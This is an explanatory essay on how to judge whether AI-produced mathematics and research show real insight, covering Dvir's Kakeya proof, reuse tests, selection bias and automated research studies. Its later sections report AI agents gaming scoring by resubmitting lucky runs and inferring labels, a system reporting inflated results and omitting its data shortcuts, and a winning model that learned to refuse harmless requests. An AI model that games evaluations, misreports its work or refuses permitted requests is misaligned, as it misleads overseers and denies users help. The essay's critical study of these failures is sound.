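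Boden separated ideas that are new to history from ideas that are new to the person who has them. A good enough literature search can test for the first kind, but the second is much harder to test for in a language model. Wood points out that when a mathematician fails to cite related work, colleagues assume they didn't know about it and had the idea independently. Colleagues can't assume this about a model that has, in some sense, read all of the related work.

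One solution is to use problems whose answers nobody has published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this in a test called First Proof. They chose ten problems they had already solved, kept the proofs private, and tried the questions on language models beforehand to check that the answers were not in the training data. Within days, someone found a partial solution to one of them online. Martin Hairer, who had contributed the problem, had overlooked a draft on his website, and the Internet Archive had kept a copy.

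## Whether others can use the method

Litt proposes waiting five years and then counting the new results that people have proved with the same ideas. This test relies on later work, whereas a literature search compares an idea with earlier work. If people can use an idea apart from the result it came from, it should eventually appear in other proofs.

Litt gave Epoch AI the example of the Kakeya conjecture over finite fields, which Zeev Dvir proved in 2008. Litt contrasted this with grinding through a hard Olympiad problem, from which he expected nothing to follow. Dvir's five-page paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* in 2009, though Litt recalled that the *Annals* had published it.

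### Dvir's proof

A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. One example is the set of remainders after division by 5. Three-dimensional space over this field has 125 points, and every line has five. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction.

In 1999 Thomas Wolff asked whether a Kakeya set in *n* dimensions must fill some fixed share of the space, however large the number of field elements, *q*, becomes. *On the size of Kakeya sets in finite fields* (Dvir, 2008) reports that the best earlier lower bound on the set's size for general *n* was about *q*^(4*n*/7). In 28 dimensions, that guarantees only about *q*¹⁶ of the space's *q*²⁸ points.

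Dvir's first version raised the bound to about *q*^(*n*−1), and Noga Alon and Terence Tao then noticed how to reach *q*^*n*. For three dimensions and *q* = 5, the improved argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a Kakeya set has at most 34 points. A polynomial of degree at most 4 in three variables has 35 coefficients. Requiring it to be zero at every point of the set gives at most 34 linear equations for those coefficients, so some solution has coefficients that are not all zero. Call this polynomial *P*.
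2. Take any direction *v*. The set contains a line in that direction, made up of the points *b* + *tv* for the five values of *t*. Along the line, *P* is a polynomial in *t* of degree at most 4, and it is zero five times. A nonzero polynomial of degree 4 has at most four zeros, so every coefficient of this one must be zero.
3. The coefficient of the highest power of *t* depends only on *v*. It is the highest-degree part of *P*, evaluated at *v*. (If *P* is *x*²*y* + *z*, for example, the coefficient of *t*³ is *v*₁²*v*₂.) So the highest-degree part of *P* is zero at *v*, and *v* could be any direction.
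4. The highest-degree part is therefore zero at all 125 points. But a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 4 can be zero at no more than 4 × 25 = 100 of them. This is a contradiction, so every Kakeya set has at least 35 points.

The same steps work for every *q* and *n*, and show that a Kakeya set fills at least 1/*n*! of the space. The idea can be stated in one sentence: a small set always lies among the zeros of some low-degree polynomial, and the lines in the set then force that polynomial to be zero in too many places. Stepanov had already used an auxiliary polynomial to count points on curves, so a strict grader might call the proof a new combination.

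Other people could use the method almost immediately. By August 2008, five months after Dvir's preprint, Shubhangi Saraf and Madhu Sudan had improved the constant in his bound in *Improved lower bound on the size of Kakeya sets over finite fields* (2008). That December, Larry Guth and Nets Katz used polynomials to settle the joints problem, which is to find the largest number of points where three lines not in one plane can meet, given a fixed number of lines in ordinary space. The following March, Ellenberg, Oberlin and Tao extended what they called "the polynomial method of Dvir" to curved spaces and proved a stronger form of the conjecture in *The Kakeya set and maximal conjectures for algebraic varieties over finite fields* (2009).

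In 2016, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved the upper limit on cap sets, about 2.756^*n*, building on work by Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach. *Roth-type theorems in additive combinatorics* (2025) presents a bound of this kind beside Dvir's theorem and starts both arguments from the fact that a polynomial with more coefficients than a set has points can vanish on the whole set. A count of reuse that stopped five years after Dvir's preprint would have included plenty of examples, but not this famous one.

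### Sources, sinks and what to count

Litt says that many conjectures are sinks rather than sources. Proving a source immediately gives other results, while a sink has few consequences of its own. Mathematicians care about a sink because a technique that can prove it shows that they have understood something. He counts Euler's conjecture on sums of powers as a sink, because naive search was hopeless and a solver had to understand where to look.

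Few other results depended on the finite-field Kakeya conjecture, either. Dvir explains that people studied it to learn about the harder question of Kakeya sets in ordinary space. An unreadable proof would have established the theorem just as well, but it would have given Saraf and Sudan no method to improve.

Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof made them all unconditional at once, although hardly anyone can explain the proof. Anyone counting results that depend on the hypothesis would therefore get a large number on the first day but learn nothing about the idea behind the proof. The five-year test should therefore count only later proofs that use the method. It would also be sensible to exclude the original solvers' own follow-ups and to compare the count with those for other papers from the same field and year, because busy fields produce more proofs.

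### Early reuse of methods from AI systems

The methods from the AI results of 2026 are all too new for Litt's test, but people have already reused a few. The clearest case is the random chain of divisors that GPT-5.4 Pro used on Erdős problem 1196 in April. By May, Alexeev and colleagues had used the same kind of chain on several other questions about sets of whole numbers.

One is an older conjecture of Erdős that no primitive set has a larger sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) than the primes, whose sum is about 1.6366. Lichtman had already proved it, and the chains give a shorter proof. Another is problem 1217, which is to find long sequences in which each number divides the next and many of the numbers belong to a given set. Here the chain runs upward from 1 and visits each large number *n* with probability close to 1/(*n* log *n*). This makes the average number of visits to the set easy to calculate,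 and some chain must visit the set at least that many times.

Przemek Chojecki, working with GPT-5.4, then used similar methods to answer problem 858. Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky observed that the method also works for polynomials over finite fields and for permutations, neither of which the original problem mentions. Alexeev and colleagues could not extend it to problem 143, which asks a similar question about real numbers that only approximately avoid dividing each other, because they could not find a structure for a chain to follow.

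This reuse is strong evidence for an insight, though not all of it was done by people. GPT-5.4 Pro, running autonomously, also produced the first proof of problem 1217. For the result about the primes, people suggested the chain and two of the lemmas, and the model helped with the rest.

A second case is a manuscript in OpenAI's October release about circuits, which compute a yes-or-no answer from *n* input bits using layers of AND and OR gates. It gives an argument that a certain function that is easy for an ordinary program needs a very large number of gates in a circuit with only three layers. The argument uses a lemma about restrictions, which fix some of the inputs to simplify the circuit. The lemma expresses what remains as a weighted sum of formulas with short clauses, where the weights can be positive or negative and their size is limited on average.

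Xie extracted this lemma from the manuscript and combined it with known ways of removing layers one at a time. The result is a bound for every fixed number of layers *D* from three upward:

number of gates ≥ 2^(*c* · (*n* log *n* / log log *n*)^(1/(*D*−1)))

where *c* is a positive constant that depends on *D*. For three layers the exponent grows slightly faster than √*n*, and for four layers slightly faster than the cube root. This is the sort of generalization we would hope to see from a reusable idea, and it took only weeks. But Xie left the proof to a separate paper, and the person who catalogued the lemma is also the person who reused it, so it says little so far about whether other specialists will.

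### How AI papers present their methods

People can reuse a method only if they can find it in the text. In *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, Ding (2026) compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The problems include the planar unit distance conjecture and singularities in the Euler equations. Ding matched each AI text with up to five human papers of similar length, which gave 31 pairs.

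Ding scored each text on six measures, five of which use the frequencies of words and two-word phrases. To score texts on explaining methods, for example, Ding trained a program to distinguish methods papers from announcements of results, then applied it to the texts on the 11 problems. The sixth measure, for linking fields, also uses the way a text connects its claims, objects and methods. The table gives the difference between AI and human texts in standard deviations of the human scores, with 95 percent intervals. Positive numbers mean the AI texts scored higher.

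| Measure | All 11 problems | 5 problems with complete AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the problem | +1.01 (0.05 to 2.08) | +0.05 (−0.24 to 0.42) |
| Linking fields | +0.86 (0.17 to 1.46) | +0.58 (−0.41 to 1.55) |
| Generality | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.23) | −0.90 (−1.57 to −0.26) |
| Stating limits | −0.72 (−1.27 to −0.19) | −0.32 (−1.44 to 0.97) |
| Raising further questions | −1.09 (−1.90 to −0.39) | −0.11 (−0.78 to 0.72) |
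| Explaining methods | −1.18 (−1.85 to −0.53) | −0.53 (−2.06 to 1.20) |

In the main comparison, AI texts put more weight on closing the problem and linking fields, and less on methods, limits and further questions, which readers need to carry the work further. The differences kept the same direction when Ding left out any one problem.

The second column is a reason for caution. The main comparison relies on structured summaries of the AI work. When Ding used complete AI texts, with partly different scoring models, every difference was in the same direction, but only the one for generality was clearly different from zero. The human papers are also unevenly distributed. Of the 58 papers, 35 are on the two fluid problems, while five problems have one paper each. The formula divides by the spread among the human papers on each problem. A single paper has no spread, and Ding gives no rule for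 those five problems.

Ding says the study measures how people and companies present research in public, not how anyone thinks. Two write-ups of the same proof, one for a press announcement and one for a journal, could get very different scores even though the reasoning behind them was identical. A write-up may therefore score low for explaining methods because nobody asked the model to describe its method, or because the company cut the description. The study doesn't cover whether people later reuse the methods, which Ding leaves to future research.

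### Cohn's argument about technical debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra work that hastily written code creates later. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn, a mathematician known for his work on sphere packing, applies the term to proofs. He argues that a discovery is only one step in a much larger process. Someone has to write it up in a useful form, and then the whole community has to master it, which takes an enormous amount of work. Until then, he thinks, the discovery is little more than words on a page. He mentions Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, which, even if it is valid, has had little effect because few people have been able to follow it.

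AI systems do the first step quickly and leave the others to people. Cohn finds that the AI solutions are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation, even when they are correct and contain important new ideas. Human work often goes through a similar stage, but people usually clean it up before publishing. Cleaning up someone else's solution is unpleasant and earns less credit than solving the problem. If solutions arrive faster than people want to digest them, the unfinished work piles up.

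Others describe the same gap in different terms. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and use, and says that a real solution has to be both. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) goes further, calling the October release industrial pollution that uses up limited human attention. That is too sweeping, because within weeks specialists had analyzed the manuscripts on matrix multiplication, built an explicit algorithm from them and proved limits on what their ingredients can achieve.

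Tao describes a harm that later cleanup cannot repair. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he compares good open problems to a resource that people are mining faster than it can renew. Even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now prompt a large AI effort to solve it before the original project has produced all it could. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions secret.

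The best reply to Cohn is that people can come to understand AI proofs later, with help from AI systems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind made the first half of this point in answer to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a related declaration by 25 Fields medallists. He wrote in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI proof, but that the same is true of some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups. András Juhász of Oxford adds in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians should try to increase public knowledge and understanding, and should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

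There is some evidence for the second half. *Monadically Dependent Graph Classes Have Almost Bounded Merge-Width* (2026) describes a theorem that its authors first proved without AI. They then gave Claude and GPT models a list of mathematical tools and asked for other proofs of two lemmas. They adopted several suggestions, including a different tool for one lemma and a new proof of the other, and wrote the text themselves. The much shorter version of the Riemann proof also came from people working with Claude.

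This reply answers the worry about ugly text better than the worry about understanding. Cohn's main claim is that nobody can acquire deep understanding passively, so people would still have to work to understand even a perfectly polished proof. But an obscure proof does no harm if nobody ever wants to extend it, just as untidy code does no harm if nobody ever needs to change it. The problem is serious for the sinks, where people mostly wanted the method.

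### Faster signs than five years

The best early sign of insight is that the method generalizes. In March 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, which Cohn had worked on for many years. About a week later she, Cohn and three colleagues extended her method to 24 dimensions. Dvir's proof and the divisor chains also led to new theorems within months or weeks.

Simplification is weaker evidence, especially now, because a shorter proof may show only that the first version was very repetitive. Before 2026, a much shorter proof usually meant that someone had understood the original. But the Riemann proof became about 150 times shorter in five days, and people still could not explain its central estimate.

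Citation counts are easy to collect, but they mostly measure interest in a topic. Litt notes that many papers cite work on the Riemann hypothesis without making progress on it. The 1996 paper that posed Erdős problem 124 had 14 citations, but it contains many problems, so most of those citations were probably to something else in it. Junk papers make the counts even less reliable. Over two months, Litt found 12 or 13 new algebraic geometry preprints that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, in the title or abstract, and all but one were nonsense. Counts can also be too low, because people stop citing a tool once everyone knows it.

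Disruption indices try to measure whether a paper replaces earlier work or adds to it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced one for patents in 2017. A common version for papers is

*D* = (*N*₁ − *N*₂) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃)

where *N*₁ later papers cite the new paper but none of its references, *N*₂ cite both, and *N*₃ cite only the references. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the index is 0.4, which suggests that people now start from the new paper.

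But the index depends on a complete bibliography, which is a problem when AI manuscripts leave out their closest precursors. Suppose the new paper omits a precursor that 30 of the 60 later papers cite. With the missing reference restored, the numbers are 30, 50 and 20, and the index falls to −0.2. The paper looked disruptive only because its bibliography was incomplete. Using this index to judge originality therefore requires checking the prior art first.

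### Where the test fails

Five years can be far too short. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, tells the story of the quintic, the equation of degree five, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied what happens to expressions when you swap their variables. For example, *ab* + *cd* takes only three values however we rearrange the four letters, which lets us reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. To do the same for degree five, he would have needed an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values, and there isn't one.

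Lagrange proved no theorem about the quintic this way, so counting results would have given his idea no credit. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula for degree five exists. Évariste Galois soon reached the same conclusion by a route that led to group theory, but the academy in Paris rejected his papers. It took decades for anyone to see that his proof was much more fruitful than Abel's. The theorem about infinite-dimensional balls that OpenAI's manuscript applied to Thompson's group had been in print for 43 years.

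A low count may also mean that nobody looked at the method. Litt estimates that for many problems only about ten people know what the words in the statement mean. One of his own results, finished in 2024, needed an ingredient that other mathematicians had proved only the year before, and he knew about it because it was close to his field. An equally good lemma in one of the 722 manuscripts of the October release may have no mathematician working close enough to notice it. Fame raises the count, because many readers will try even a mediocre trick from the proof of a celebrated theorem on their own problems.

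AI systems raise a newer difficulty because they may reuse methods that people never learn. A Lean file can import a lemma by name without anyone reading its proof. Suppose that by 2031 models have used chains of theta lifts, the device in the Riemann proof, in a hundred other proofs, and no person can explain any of them. Litt's count would be 100, and a forecaster would rightly conclude that the device is powerful. But people would not have gained the understanding that Litt considers the real value of a theorem. He says that an AI system can't understand something for him.

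In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, fears that impressive results will keep piling up while the number of people willing and able to make sense of them shrinks. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians have to decide what they value when proofs are easy to produce, and that no machine can decide for them. If they value understanding, they should count reuse by people separately from reuse by machines. They can do this only when papers disclose who supplied which step, as Alexeev and colleagues did for each of their main theorems.

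## Judging AI experiments and papers outside mathematics

An AI system that improves a training method or proposes a biological mechanism supports its claim with measurements rather than a proof. Measurements vary from one run to the next, so an evaluator first has to check whether the improvement is real. In experimental work, grinding usually means trying many settings and keeping whichever scores best. Insight means finding a mechanism, an explanation of why something works that also predicts what will happen under new conditions.

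### Why the best of many tries misleads

Suppose a model gets 70 percent of a certain kind of question right in the long run, and we test it on 100 of them. Chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. Then suppose a search produces 1,000 variants of the model, all exactly as good as the original, and we test each one on its own set of 100 questions. The average score will be about 70 percent, but if the noise is normally distributed, we should expect the top score to be about 3.2 standard deviations higher, or roughly 85 percent. Someone who saw only the top score would report a gain of about 15 points, even though none of the changes improved the model.

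The bias grows slowly with the number of tries, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 tries to 2.5 for 100. Longer tests reduce it much faster, because they shrink the standard deviation. With 10,000 questions, the best of 1,000 equally good variants would score only about 1.5 points too high.

Real variants differ in quality, so the winner usually is better than average, though by less than its score suggests. If true quality varies with standard deviation *s* and the noise has standard deviation *e*, both normal, then

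expected true lead = measured lead × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

When quality and noise vary equally, half of the winner's lead over the average is real, but when noise varies twice as much as quality, only a fifth of the lead is real.

The simplest remedy is a held-out test, which uses data the search never used. In the example, the winner should score about 70 percent on fresh questions. This works only once, because a researcher who dislikes the held-out score and tries another candidate has made the held-out data part of the search.

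Another remedy is ablation, removing one component of a method at a time and measuring how much performance drops. It can show that nine of a method's ten tricks do nothing. But results vary between runs, so each reduced version needs several. And if two components do the same job, removing only one may change nothing.

The most demanding test is a prediction that the researchers write down before they run the experiment. Ablation shows which part of a method matters, and a successful prediction about new conditions suggests that the researchers also know why that part matters.

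Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran into most of these problems at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

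The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices), kept the luckiest model, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell.

The 0.97 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and the transfer tests are more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for programming. This is the kind of mechanism we want, though it would have been stronger evidence if it had been predicted before the test. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude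 Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

### Thirty human ideas against an automated search

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported a larger experiment with more safeguards. It covered ten ways in which a model can misbehave:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
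- jailbreaks, or obeying harmful requests in disguise
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any score. It trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program tested that model on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agent could not see. A monitoring model rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

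A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Going from 60 to 80 percent closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method with 0.9, 0.6 and 0 scored 0, and an agent could not win by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20 percent.

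The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 scores should be about 2.6 standard deviations too high by chance, compared with about 1 for the best of four, the typical number of human ideas per failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but it can't explain the result on deception. On a benchmark of 200 questions where the untrained model scores 50 percent, luck of that size would close less than 20 percent of the gap. The agents' advantage is probably real, but it comes from comparing a search with feedback to a first draft.

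Thirty agent runs that each began with one researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that began without one. In a separate test on jailbreaks, some teams' agents each started from a different human idea, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

### What the winning methods were

On deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning idea were both based on consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question. Both proposals cite earlier papers on this method. A model trained this way might learn to contradict anything a user adds, so both included true statements as controls. The agents' version went a little further, using pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model could then tell when to object only by judging whether the statement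 was true.

That refinement is a small idea that people can state and try elsewhere. It also implies that removing the true half of each pair should make the model start "correcting" true statements, which an ablation could check. But most of the method already existed, and a human researcher had independently chosen the same starting point.

For sycophancy, the researchers reran the whole search with some techniques forbidden. Agents that could use any data, but only ordinary training on example answers, closed at most 4.5 percent of the gap. Also letting them train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7 percent. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4 percent. The best method first shifted the copy's internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy, so the model was trained to match a less sycophantic copy. The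 type of training therefore mattered much more than the choice of data, at least in this one case with a single run per condition.

The agents rarely proposed methods far from those in the literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach close to a published one. When the researchers required proposals that another model rated as surprising, the winning methods matched or beat the original ones on the benchmarks. In conversations outside the benchmarks, the surprising method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

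### When a higher score means a better method

The winning methods carried over to new tests and larger models. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, an auditing model invented new scenarios and talked to the trained model for up to five turns. The agents' methods reduced bad behavior in almost every condition.

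Scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops did not fail the check on general abilities because it had too few questions to reliably detect ones smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

The number of benchmarks the agents worked on made a large difference. When a team of agents tried to improve only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winner closed 70.9 percent of the gap there. On two others it closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, meaning the model got worse on the second. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winners' average change on benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero. These agents had the same abilities as those in the main study. Tricks that worked on only one benchmark were much less useful when agents had to improve several different ones.

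Even with several targets, the highest scores may mean little. On deception, the auditing model rated the untrained model 7.5 on a scale where lower is better. A method from the bottom of the ranking got 8.1, one from the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7, so the audit showed no improvement from the middle of the ranking to the top. We would expect this if the top methods were about equally good and their order was due to luck, though Chen and colleagues point out that there may also be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks. On prompt injection, the winner was slightly better than the middle method, at 2.1 compared with 2.5.

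Some agents knowingly tried to exploit this luck. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

Search can also find an unwanted way to satisfy a good measure. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. The top version scored 48.0, but it had learned to refuse harmless requests, so a rule set in advance disqualified it. The best version that passed scored 21.6. Without that rule, the agents would have reported more than twice the progress, much of it from a model less willing to help.

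All of this depends on having something to measure, so a held-out benchmark can't help with tasks for which nobody knows how to write one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated work on these tasks could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

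### The AI Scientist and its reviewed paper

A research paper is harder to score than a trained model, so developers of automated science systems have turned to peer review. Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, built the AI Scientist to carry out whole machine-learning projects. The system proposes ideas, discards those that closely resemble papers it can find, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results. At each stage of the experiments, it continues from the version that performed best.

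For *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received an average score of 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell below it. The team withdrew the top-scoring paper afterward, as planned.

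The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference, and the team judged none of its three papers good enough for the main conference. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit them. Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but the one-in-three success rate applies only to the papers people selected. The system's own rate would be lower if the discarded outputs were worse.

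Outside assessments were less favorable. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried the first version of the system on recommendation software. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Its novelty check approved micro-batching, a standard way of splitting training data into small groups, as novel. In an experiment meant to save energy, the system reported better accuracy while using more computing power. The system ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the coding errors are weak evidence of what current models can do.

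The design of the system raises a more lasting problem. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for it in the system's second version and in another system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task about sequences of colored shapes so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. For each of 20 projects, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results, then reversed only the test scores. A sound procedure would ignore the test scores, so its choices would not change.

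Before the reversal, the AI Scientist never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results over 200 trials. After it, the system chose that candidate 49 percent of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 percent. Both systems therefore tend to report whichever experiment happened to do well on the test, which builds the best-of-many error into the software. A better language model would not necessarily remove this error, because the selection step would still have access to the test scores.

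In another experiment, Luo and colleagues made 20 percent of the test labels wrong, so a legitimate method should score about 80 percent at most. The AI Scientist twice reported 100 percent. In such runs it had often used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

Peer reviewers would have trouble noticing such flaws from the paper alone. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw using only the finished papers, it was right 51 percent of the time, about as good as guessing. With the code and the logs of every experiment, it was right 74 percent of the time. The logs matter because they record how many experiments the AI system that did the research tried before it chose one to report.

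### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents, built on Gemini models, that propose hypotheses for people to test. The agents generate ideas, debate them and revise the best ones. The system's most famous success concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. These elements build their own protein shells, as viruses do, but need a tail to inject their DNA into a new cell. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues wanted to know how the same elements had reached so many bacterial species. Years of experiments showed that the elements take tails from different viruses that infect bacteria.

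Before publishing this result, the researchers gave the co-scientist the question. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that the right answer was among the system's suggestions after two days. Penadés says it ranked first of five. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) chose an unpublished result because testing a new hypothesis from scratch can take decades (*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*).

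The system could not have read the final answer, but *Google AI* (2025), a blog post that cites New Scientist, points out that the input included a 2023 paper by Penadés's team with a version of the hypothesis. At that time the team thought the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later found that the elements also pick up tails floating outside cells. Penadés said that all the pieces were already in print and that the system put them together.

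This makes the hypothesis a recombination with very close prior art. The remaining step was to drop the restriction to a single cell, and the system may have done this simply by overlooking it. That could still be useful, since the restriction had held the researchers back. But this is one question, chosen by people who knew the answer, and the evidence for the hypothesis came from their laboratory.

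Another of the five suggestions would make a better test. Penadés said that his group had never thought of it and had started to work on it. If it turns out to be right, the system will have predicted the result in advance. More such cases may follow, because Google DeepMind (2026) published its latest work on the system in *Nature* in May and announced that individual researchers would get access.

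### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Famous successes are weak evidence of how good a typical AI idea is, so some researchers have collected ratings of many ideas. In an earlier study, experts in language technology rated research proposals without knowing who wrote them, and judged those from an AI system more novel than those from other experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested 43 of the ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI system. They randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on it. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers blind. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

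| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 ideas the final difference could be chance. Researchers received their ideas at random, so the drop did not come from carrying out only the highest-rated ones. It may have come partly from how the AI system chose its proposals. The system generated thousands of ideas per topic and ranked the survivors in a tournament judged by a language model. Because the tournament compared written proposals, it may have favored ideas that read well over ideas that work.

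Some of the apparent novelty was also copying, which reviewers in most rating studies have no particular reason to suspect. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written proposals and papers, assume plagiarism, and look for the source. The experts judged that 18 either matched an earlier method step by step or took much of their method from a few papers without credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these, or 24 percent of the 50. The 12 include three of ten sample papers from the AI Scientist and two of four published examples from the earlier rating study.

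The experts had limited time, so they may have missed other cases. But people asked whether someone has copied their work may be inclined to say yes. All 50 documents came from AI systems, so we don't know how many human proposals would fail if experts searched with the same suspicion. Still, the result shows that a high novelty rating is weak evidence of a new idea unless the rater has looked for prior art.

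These studies used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models that are now old. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (July 2026), a follow-up, instead examines whether AI ideas as a group resemble the range of ideas in published human papers. This could reveal a system whose ideas are each reasonable but all much alike, like those of the agents that worked on sycophancy.

The alignment experiment of August 2026 is the closest recent counterpart to the study of 43 ideas, because it also judged ideas by carrying them out. The AI agents won this time, but they could learn from every failure, while the human researchers submitted one untested plan at a time. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same number of trials, or test the first idea from each.

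## How reliable human and machine judges are

Most of these tests depend on someone's judgment. A literature search can find the closest earlier work, but a person or a model has to decide how far the new step goes beyond it. Someone also has to decide which simpler search is a fair baseline and which later papers actually use a method. The nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof had all studied the same argument but differed on how original it was. If judges usually differ that much, whether a result counts as grinding or insight may depend mostly on who judges it.

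### Whether mathematicians agree about proofs

Matthew Inglis, who studies mathematics education, and the philosopher Andrew Aberdein studied what mathematicians mean when they call a proof deep, elegant or beautiful. In *Beauty is not simplicity* (2015), they found that such opinions vary along four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated. For *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein then asked a group of mathematicians to rate one proof on these dimensions, and the mathematicians disagreed widely on all four.

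Studies that ask judges to make comparisons, however, have found agreement. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition. The mathematicians agreed extremely well on which proofs explained more, though some of their choices conflicted with claims in the philosophical literature. Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, used the same technique with British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates, and reported that opinions about beauty agreed within and across these groups.

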